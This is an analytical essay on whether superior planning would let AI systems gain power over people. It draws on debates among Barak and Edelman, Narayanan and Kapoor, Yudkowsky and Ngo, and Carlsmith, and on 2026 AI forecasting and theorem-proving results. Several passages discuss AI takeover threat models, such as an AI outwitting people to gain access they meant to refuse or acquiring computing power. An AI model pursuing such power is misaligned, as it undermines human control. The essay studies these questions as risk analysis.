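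The human brain could still be necessary for all of this, even though it changed little.

Culture may also have shaped the brain. *The origins of human cumulative culture* presents advanced human cognition as a result of cumulative culture. As people came to depend more on shared knowledge, natural selection favoured those who were better at passing it on and solving problems together. If so, the differences between human and chimpanzee minds, which are supposed to explain human culture, are partly a result of it.

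### How the kayak got its keel

Boyd and colleagues describe an invention to which planning, accident and copying all contributed. When guns reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters could not use them from kayaks, because the kayak veered off course while they aimed. In 1824, a well-known hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak. When that failed, he fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger hunters copied it. Embarrassed by how crude their versions were, they hid them under the water, and found that they could now shoot from their kayaks. Over the next fifty years, other small improvements produced the modern keel.

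Reimer had a goal and some idea of what might achieve it, so the first version came from planning. The crucial improvement was an accident, and copying preserved it. On this combined view, planning is one source of new ideas, and culture keeps the ones that work. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that over generations, a population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence can produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent.

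Reasoning can do harm when people's models are incomplete. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious illness over many years. Someone who stopped soaking it once it tasted safe would be reasoning sensibly from an incomplete model, and would do better to copy their neighbours.

But copying works only while conditions stay much the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or a new environment. Planning therefore seems to help people for the same reason it would have helped the beavers with the silent pipe. But even the planners of the Large Hadron Collider depended on inherited physics.

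### What an AI inherits

The cognitive account suggests that an AI with much better causal reasoning could gain power quickly, as human hunters did over their prey. But prey such as armadillos cannot change their defences within their lifetimes, whereas people can change a password in a minute and a law in months. The AI's advantage would depend on how much faster it could find weaknesses than people could repair them.

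The cultural account implies that even a brilliant agent can do little without inherited knowledge. This offers limited reassurance about today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so do not start like Carlsmith's untaught human. But people have this knowledge too. If humans became more powerful than chimpanzees mainly because chimpanzees lacked cumulative culture, the comparison gives less reason to expect an AI that shares our culture to gain the same advantage over us.

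Writing also leaves out much practical knowledge, which people learn from each other by watching and practising. Franklin's library did not save his men, and the Polar Inuit remembered kayaks but could not build them. An AI may be able to describe how to make a waterproof seam and still need a robot or a person with enough skill to sew it.

An AI could gain a larger advantage from how quickly it passes on what it learns. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to copy and edit than brains, and that it is easier to transfer information between them. A person who learns to build kayaks may spend years teaching someone else. If one copy of an AI learns something useful, its developers could add it to the training of later versions, or let other copies read its notes. An epidemic could not destroy this knowledge if somebody kept a backup. If human power comes mainly from accumulating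 culture, AI systems that accumulate it faster could become very powerful without any single copy planning much better than a person.

However, AI copies that learn only from each other have the same problem as the hunters who copied other copiers. Some of them still have to find out what works, and experiments can take time however quickly the results spread. Identical copies may also try similar things, so a thousand of them could produce fewer new ideas than a thousand different people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory studies and reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups and in partially connected ones. This may be because people who do not see everything the others are doing explore more varied solutions. AI copies that shared every result at once might lose that variety, and their mistakes could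 spread as quickly as their discoveries.

A very capable AI might also have less use for culture. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes simulated agents that learn from others mainly when their own abilities are intermediate. Less able agents have nothing reliable to teach each other, and more able ones can manage alone. Ability here is relative to the difficulty of the environment, so even a highly capable AI could depend on shared knowledge if its tasks were hard enough.

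Researchers can separate planning from inheritance more cleanly in AI systems than in people. They could give copies of one model a series of difficult tasks, let some copies read notes from earlier ones, and vary how long each copy can reason before acting. If notes helped only the copies that had time to reason, or reasoning helped only the copies that had notes, it would make little sense to ask which of the two caused their success.

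## Do the returns to better planning diminish?

Planning can help an agent a good deal, but the benefit has limits. A taxi driver can often save time by checking the traffic before setting out, but can't work out where the jams will be on a particular afternoon next year, however well they reason. If most of what matters for power is that hard to predict, AI systems that plan much better than people may gain little from it.

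### The argument from chaos

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) make this argument about long-term strategy. They divide goals by how soon the results can be judged. People can judge software, a scientific paper or a bridge design as soon as it is finished, but they cannot judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at much of the work that can be judged quickly, including engineering and hacking. They accept, for the sake of argument, that developers could build an AI that pursues goals over years, but they doubt that it would have much advantage over people who use AI only for short-term work.

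Their main reason is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially, so a forecast soon becomes useless. The weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson write in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similar, because they contain so many hard-to-predict people who react to one another. Far enough ahead, even the best planner can do no better than a rule of thumb that anyone can use.

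On this view, extra skill helps most with questions of medium difficulty. Barak and Edelman cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip both questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer. In a proposed correction, one commenter on the essay said that making the best possible forecast may take more and more skill as the horizon lengthens, but that the skill brings less benefit, because even the best possible forecast is then barely better than the rule of thumb.

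Barak and Edelman add that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through 100 actions only 0.6% of the time, so it rarely finds out whether the whole strategy works. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which someone running a company cannot do.

### What a thousandfold improvement buys

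AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how quickly chaos defeats prediction in a simplified pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, two balls that hit one of them at slightly different points leave in slightly different directions. By the next bounce, the gap between their paths is at least five times as wide:

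gap after n bounces ≥ starting gap × 5^n

If a player can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre, the gap is over 6 cm after four bounces, which is wider than a disk. If the player could aim a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, the gap would reach 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. The improvement adds only about eight bounces, and no amount of intelligence can add many more because quantum mechanics rules out aiming much more precisely than that.

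The same sum applies to anything that multiplies by a fixed amount at each step:

extra steps = log(improvement) ÷ log(growth per step)

Nobody knows how fast prediction errors grow in business or politics, but suppose they double every week. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would then extend predictions by about ten weeks, because 2^10 is 1,024, and another thousandfold improvement would add only about ten more.

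The arithmetic is similar for searching through possible plans. With ten options at each step, every extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so a planner with a thousand times as much computing power can search three steps further ahead.

| What grows | Growth per step | Extra reach from a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball errors | 5 times per bounce | About 4 bounces |
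| Errors that double weekly | 2 times per week | About 10 weeks |
| Sequences with ten options per step | 10 times per step | 3 steps |
| Sequences with two options worth considering | 2 times per step | About 10 steps |

The last row shows one way round the problem. A planner that can quickly tell which two of the ten options are worth examining can search more than three times as deep with the same computing, which makes good judgement more valuable than a faster computer. Game-playing programs use a neural network's first guesses in this way.

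But no planner can rely on finding such a shortcut every time. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that a standard form of planning problem, in which each action has conditions that must hold and facts that it changes, is PSPACE-complete. This means that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even if each action has only two conditions and two effects. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Sometimes even writing the plan down takes too long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks.

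Bylander's result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how hard ordinary problems are. Anyone can learn a short rule that gives the next move in the Towers of Hanoi, and language models have already produced correct formal plans hundreds of steps long.

These sums also measure how far ahead an agent can predict, not how much it gains by predicting further. Ten more weeks of warning may be of little use to a baker but very useful to a government before an epidemic. In a contest, an agent may only need to predict slightly further ahead than its opponent to win.

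### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, although nobody can predict the ball for long. As AI Impacts explains, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's motion is chaotic.

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point about intelligence in general. People deal with the weather partly by forecasting it, but mostly by finding ways to cope with whatever happens. A family with a heated house doesn't need to know in June which January nights will be cold. Contracts, spare parts and insurance likewise reduce how much a firm has to predict. One commenter suggested that a capable AI asked for a plan would choose one that didn't depend on unpredictable events.

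Correcting course helps too. Suppose again that errors double every week, and that a firm knows its stock level to within 1%. If nobody checks for ten weeks, the error grows to more than ten times the stock. If somebody counts the stock every week and adjusts the orders, the error never exceeds 2%, even over years.

Correcting course works only if the agent can keep observing and can still change what it is doing. A firm can change its prices every week, but it can't easily move a factory. Long-range foresight is therefore most valuable for decisions that are hard to reverse. Another commenter pointed out that opponents can correct course too. An opponent who checks the situation often can undo a clever intervention with much less intelligence than it took to devise, and one who makes some choices at random is hard to predict.

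The other way to cope is to use good approximations. A delivery company with a hundred stops doesn't need the shortest possible route, because a computer can within seconds find one that is almost as short.

Chaos therefore limits power less than it limits prediction. But most of these methods also help agents that plan badly. A heated house keeps everyone in it warm, however well they plan. A firm that checks its stock every week needs less foresight than one that checks once a year, but it does need to notice changes and respond quickly. An AI could do this much better than a person without seeing any further ahead.

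Another objection, raised when Barak and Edelman posted their essay on a forum for AI researchers, is that the usual results about chaos concern systems that vary within fixed limits, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time, so an agent could aim to have more of both without predicting the details. Barak replied that the growth is the predictable part, which a simple model captures about as well as a complicated one, and that the rest is noise. His reply works well for forecasting growth but less well for causing it, because inventing a better battery takes unusual ability, even though anyone can predict that batteries will improve.

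### Two firms

Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument by imagining two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely.

In the first firm, an AI adviser might simulate the effects of a decision and recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand the reason and check later whether market share grew. In the second firm, the AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen because it has a good answer to every reply. The strategy might take years to show results, and the board would have to trust it until then. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would give that trust, or that such intricate strategies would work in an unpredictable world. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human engineer without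 AI tools, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

One reader thought the jobs were in the wrong groups. Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete a proof, whereas many chief executives concentrate on the next quarter's results and many politicians on the next election. Another reader objected that an AI does not need to be better at strategy in general, because a single strategy that gave it a decisive advantage would be enough.

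A third objection is that even if long plans bring poor returns, an AI that understood this would make short plans in the areas where it was strongest, such as breaking into computers. Barak answered that people would have AI tools to defend their computers, so attackers and defenders would both become stronger. That is reasonable if the two sides have tools of similar quality and the defenders use theirs everywhere it matters.

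The difference between the two firms may also be smaller than it looks. The online post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known sceptics about AI gaining power, has described AI "oracles" to which human chief executives could defer on most big decisions. If a chief executive approves nearly everything the oracle recommends, the human is in charge mainly in name.

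In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested language models and people on one part of a chief executive's job, judging which ventures will succeed. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training data ended. The models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. 346 managers each did the same for some of the pairs, and three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects.

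The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, while the best human got about 60% right. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for Gemini and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the humans. Combining human and AI judgements did no better than the best model alone, which is some evidence against the idea that a human with an AI adviser will keep up with an AI.

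These results count against the view that AI loses its advantage as soon as success depends on what thousands of people decide. They provide much less evidence about strategy over a decade. The campaigns were already running, so the outcomes were only weeks away, and nobody had to invent a venture, run it or respond to a rival.

### Leaders' test scores

Barak and Edelman also offer some data on human leaders. Dal Bó and colleagues had compared the occupations of Swedish men with their results on the army's entrance tests:

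| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
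| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm scores higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman grant that intelligence includes more than such tests measure, but they think AI's main advantage will be in processing information quickly, which the tests roughly measure. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

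This does not follow if leadership depends on many traits. Suppose sixteen independent traits, such as cognitive ability, stamina and charm, matter equally, and firms choose leaders from the top 0.1% by total score. The leaders would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total score, but only 0.84 on each trait. That is very close to the Swedish figure for large firms, yet a higher cognitive score would still make someone a better leader. The example does support a weaker version of Barak and Edelman's claim, because cognitive ability would be only one of sixteen traits that mattered.

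The table also shows that the heads of larger firms have higher scores. A commenter pointed to *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which uses the same Swedish data. It finds that chief executives' cognitive ability rises with both firm size and pay, though the effect is not very large. Another commenter thought chief executives' high pay was a sign that their ability makes a large difference to a firm.

The most serious problem is that all of these people are human, and the group averages differ by less than one standard deviation. Even a perfect study of Swedish executives could not show what a mind far outside the human range would achieve, just as comparing faster and slower postmen could not show how many parcels a van can deliver.

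### How much room is left above human forecasters?

Forecasting competitions give a more direct test, because AI systems take part in them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think these events are partly random and that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Scott Alexander, who disagrees with them about much else, quotes the prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and calls it a great test case.

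So far, AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but not clearly overtaken them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

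*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI systems had probably matched skilled people on its own set of questions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had doubted a year earlier that language models were suited to the task. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the best systems may be repeating the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. When one earlier model was given those prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

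Parity with humans fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but we would also see it if performance were still rising and had just reached the human level. We should know in the next year or two whether performance levels off.

The possible gains may be modest. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others in which prediction markets had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models of football games and film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for instance by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. World events are less evenly balanced. Alexander then guesses how good a forecaster could be, using comparisons such as how far chess programs have surpassed human champions. If a good prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that then happened, the best possible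 forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%, though Alexander admits that the calculation is rough.

A small advantage can still add up. An agent that wins 54% of its even-money bets has a more than 99% chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets. But an agent may also use up the opportunities to profit from its advantage. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

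These contests also leave out conditional forecasts, which planners need most because they have to know what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions comes about.

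### Power that people can withhold

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which does not depend on chaos, is about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They say that power is what matters about AI and that intelligence is a poor guide to it. In their view, people owe their power to technology, and AI is another technology that can increase its users' power. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society, with the benefits and risks arising only when people deploy it. Since people control where they deploy AI, they can refuse to give it power.

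If they are right, better planning could bring an AI little extra power even in a perfectly predictable world. The online essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a chess game in which the superintelligence has only a king and pawns. An ordinary player with a full set of pieces would easily win.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn would have been enough to put the human ahead again, according to Alexander's essay on forecasting. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Their play has improved enormously, but that handicap is still much smaller than a queen, which Alexander counts as eight pawns. Outside chess, though, an agent that starts with few resources can set out to get more.

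The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also defends the distinction between intelligence and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence means being able to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. *AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the same year, answers that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. Powerful people may not be the cleverest, but they hire the physicists, and an AI could hire people and other AIs too.

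Another objection in the reply is that technology itself came from intelligence. This is a fair objection to treating the two as rival explanations, especially if AI systems begin to invent technology themselves. But those who invent a technology don't always control it. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians decided how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people keeping that kind of control, even when they understand the technology much less well than the AI that designed it.

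According to the reply, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty by comparing AI with people who use AI. Every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people, whoever makes the decisions. Its example is again chess. After losing to a computer, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people teamed up with computers, and for years these teams beat computers playing alone. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything. If that happens in business, people will keep their power only as long as the AI does what they want or they can stop it.

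Whether people can stop an AI depends partly on how much control they have already given it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to be cautious, because a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. The reply points out that the American armed forces already use AI widely, that many people let it answer their emails, and that AI companies in a race may put up with errors to move faster. Letting an AI answer emails is much less risky than letting it control a power station, and people have more reason to be careful as the stakes rise. But a firm that withholds access may lose business to one that doesn't, even when everyone agrees that caution is wise.

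The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor comes from its belief that AI will start to improve itself, with each improvement helping to produce the next. The group expects this to begin within two to ten years and eventually to produce AI so capable that present arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. That would answer doubts about ability, such as the prediction about forecasting. It would answer the argument about access only if a capable enough AI could get access that people meant to refuse. To do that, it would have to outwit or persuade people who had other AI systems helping them.

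## Can an AI be highly capable without being a planner?

An AI has a reason to outwit people only if they stand in the way of something it is pursuing. Developers might avoid this danger by building AI that is extremely good at mathematics or medicine but doesn't plan to achieve anything in the world. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo debated whether this is possible, in the dialogue whose readers argued about outcome pumps. AI has since proved theorems that seemed far out of reach, so we can now check some of their claims.

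### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo thought that AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much less agentic. He used "agency" to mean roughly having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. For example, an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better than any human mathematician and still have no goals outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky replied that people who expect this don't see how much hard problems have in common. Each has a choice of inputs, a process that turns the chosen input into a result, and a standard for scoring the result. Solving the problem means finding an input that leads to a high score. In mathematics, the input might be a series of steps, and the standard might be whether they prove the theorem. In engineering, the input might be a bridge design, and the standard might be whether the bridge stands up. On this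 view, an AI that becomes very good at one kind of search has much of what it needs for the others.

He compared this to driving cars of different colours. Developers might be able to train an AI to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't make it excellent at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. He also pointed out that people prove theorems with brains that evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. The brain has no region for designing cars, as it does for seeing.

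Ngo replied that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other, so evolution favoured seeking power and did very little to make people good at science. Developers who train an AI on science select for different traits. Ngo therefore expected an AI as good as Einstein at science to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but thought that people would overestimate how good at science developers could make an AI without also making it good at taking over the world.

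Ngo and Yudkowsky both drew on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Ngo noted that it could do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky noted that one fairly simple system had learned many different things, whereas the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in each field. Today's language models can do far more, but their developers have trained them on mathematics, programming and much else, so their range doesn't show whether skill in one field would have produced skill in the others. A better test would be to train a model only on mathematics and see how well it plans a delivery round.

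### A rulebook for everything

Ngo also suggested that an AI might have something like obedience as its rough aim, instead of an outcome such as more paperclips. Yudkowsky asked in reply why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Getting food is a simple goal, but how to get it depends on the season, the weather and what the animals are doing. A hunter can look around and work out what to do. A rulebook that did equally well would need a rule for every situation the hunter might meet, so it would be too long for anyone to write.

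The lookup table for varied goals has this same problem, and a network might again avoid it by learning a compact procedure instead of planning. Yudkowsky gives the example of a cat. When it fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may follow all over its brain. Later, each part of the brain responds as past successes and failures have shaped it to, and the cat catches a mouse, even though an observer might find no part searching for a way to do it. Yudkowsky thought that people do more explicit searching, and that this is partly why people have spaceships and cats don't.

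Ngo gave the example of a person who writes a long poem line by line. The poem can be highly polished even if the person never plans more than a few words ahead. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous whatever method it uses. His claim is hard to test for the same reason as the broader version of the claim in the Arbital entry, which also covers systems that get results without planning.

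Rules can also be worth having when they work less well than planning. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on AI risk, commented that people like other agents to follow rules because this makes them easier to predict and trust. People accept some loss of competence in exchange. Developers could make the same choice, as long as their competitors don't gain too much by choosing differently.

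### From theorems to research

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI getting better at proving theorems might gain the ability to take over the world relatively slowly. They disagreed more about science, which differs from pure mathematics in three ways that came up in the dialogue. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to form hypotheses about the real world. It may also have to design experiments, which involves planning about the real world because the AI must search for a set-up whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

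Ngo thought that an AI could have a little planning ability without having a lot. An AI that analyses data from a particle collider needs to know much less about influencing the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky answered that how much of the ability an AI has matters less than what it takes to have any. He gave the example of making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when producing one would have been almost as hard as producing a hundred million.

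Ngo also suggested that an AI might be able to pursue a goal only for a short time. An AI trained on experiments that take a few hours or days might analyse the data very well but forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because its training had never required long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought that such limits might help but would be unreliable. He recalled that a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens had coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension and would have been only a little surprised by a hundredfold one. AIs can now complete much longer tasks, so GPT-3's tendency to lose track of what it was doing was a poor guide to later models.

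A longer argument from 2024 is that AI capable of large-scale scientific research must be approximately consequentialist. It starts from how people specify tasks. Someone can tell an assistant how to bake a cake step by step, or ask for a cake and let the assistant find a recipe. Nobody can give step-by-step instructions for curing cancer, because nobody knows the steps. People can only describe the outcome, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

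The research would also run into unforeseen obstacles. As with the hunter's rulebook, nobody could list all the answers in advance, so the AI would have to work out new approaches as it went. In this argument, a goal is consequentialist if knowing the final state of the world is enough to tell whether the AI succeeded. Curing a patient is such a goal, because we can tell whether the patient is cured without knowing how the AI did it. A rule such as "don't lie" is different, because we have to look at what the AI did along the way.

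This is a good argument for planning, but it shows less about which outcomes the AI would aim at. One reader compared research to chess. A chess program can choose excellent moves without trying to stop anyone from turning it off, and an AI could similarly choose outputs for their scientific value without considering their effect on the world. The reply was that research is much harder to keep inside a narrow domain. A chess program never needs to know where its computer is, but an AI that runs experiments may need more equipment or computing power, and may have reasons to acquire them.

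### Why developers might build planners anyway

Even if capable AI doesn't have to plan, developers may still prefer AI that does. Carlsmith asks how strong this incentive is for systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
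- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models it plans with are good enough to predict what it would gain from having more power over people and its surroundings.

A strategically aware system could answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power?" about as well as a person can. AlphaGo couldn't, because its model covers only the Go board, but a current language model probably could, since it has learned from text about computers and AI. The definition also requires the system to use this knowledge in its planning. A system that writes a business plan on request, without choosing its words to advance an objective of its own, doesn't meet that requirement.

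Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan, and puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product or winning an election requires choosing actions that will lead to a certain result, often in a new situation with little room for trial and error. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who observes that people who use a map application would rather be taken to their destination than get good directions and drive themselves.

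Carlsmith's second reason is that planners may be the cheapest systems to build. Training one system with a broad understanding of the world and adapting it to many jobs could cost less than automating each job separately. He compares this to making tables when flammable wood is the only material, or the cheapest. People will make flammable tables even if customers would be just as happy with fire-resistant ones.

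The third reason is that planning may appear without anyone intending it, for example in a system that developers trained only to predict text. In 2021, Carlsmith could offer this only as a possibility. Evidence of look-ahead inside chess and Sokoban networks has since made it more plausible, although those networks had a board and clear goals.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need a plan, and perhaps the tasks that bring power are similar. Specialised systems, like specialised factory workers, may need to know little about what is going on elsewhere. Developers could also avoid building planners because of the dangers. And people have often been wrong when they argued that an AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with very little of the broad understanding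 of their surroundings that someone might have expected them to need.

### Many small services

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single powerful agent. He pictured advanced AI as many services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating documents or testing designs for aircraft parts. People would combine these services as needed, and no service would have open-ended goals.

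Carlsmith agrees that systems like these may do much of the work in an automated economy, but he doubts that dividing up the work always removes the planner. He imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems:

1. One proposes plans for the company.
2. Another predicts how each plan would affect long-term earnings.
3. Another predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical.
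4. The last divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems.

Together, the four services plan how to maximise the company's earnings, although none of them is designed to do so alone. Somebody combined them for that purpose. A buyer who asks whether each service is safe on its own could therefore miss what they do together.

The division still has advantages. A person could do the third job, for example, and reject plans that the other systems had no reason to reject. Carlsmith expects pressure to remove such people as AI gets faster, because waiting for them would slow it down. Drexler disagrees. Either way, the person has to affect the result, unlike the chief executive who defers to an oracle.

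This makes the incentives harder to predict. A company could end up with a planner even if it buys only bounded services, or it could buy a capable planner and use it only for bounded tasks. The mathematical results of 2026 are closer to the second case.

### The theorems of 2026

In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. It would learn an enormous number of fairly shallow patterns through self-play and combine them with a very deep search. He was not sure that this would work, but his view did not rule it out. A difficult proof by AI would therefore not have contradicted him, and how the AI found the proof matters more than the fact that it did.

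The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that the zeros of the function that determine the primes all lie on a certain line. By August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. Anthropic then announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked for another attempt, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which were other copies of Claude working on parts of the problem. The subagents ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's proofs. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement,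 such as "keep going".

A person set the goal, and Claude decided how to pursue it. Claude also did a great deal of search, generating approaches, testing them and dropping the ones that failed. The new result was a by-product that nobody had asked for. Afterwards, Claude had subagents look for counterexamples and search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result, and it offered to write a paper. Claude showed a lot of initiative within one task, but it might have stopped after the first 650 ideas if Sumner had not asked it to continue.

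In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a kind of logic puzzle where the task is to determine whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the number to try. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis was that any method would need exponentially growing time in the worst case.

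OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), published the next day, gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Neither result provides a practical shortcut for every hard problem. Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal version of Claude, and the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *The Sky Has Fallen in Computer Science* (2026) that the model found the core algorithm with no human intervention. This is more independence than in August, when Sumner had to ask for a second attempt. But a model can work alone on a problem that somebody else chose.

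On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. People contributed more in this case. In the account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead and "far outpaced" him near the end. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts with a related result from OpenAI.

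MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that the problem had attracted Alpöge since his student days. The lasting goal was therefore his, and Claude worked on a proof because he asked it to.

### What the proofs do and don't settle

These systems plan, so they are not examples of high capability without planning. Claude broke a large problem into parts, assigned them and changed its approach when one failed. Claude is also a general language model that writes software and answers questions about cooking, unlike the narrow theorem-prover that Yudkowsky had in mind. This fits his view that such skills tend to come together, although training on all of them would produce the same pattern.

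Yudkowsky was probably less right about how developers would first build very powerful AI. He doubted that they would do it with systems like GPT-3, partly because nobody could make GPT-3 search more deeply by changing a setting, as they could with MuZero. Users can now do this with language models by letting them reason for longer or giving them more subagents, and the August result took 31 million tokens of output.

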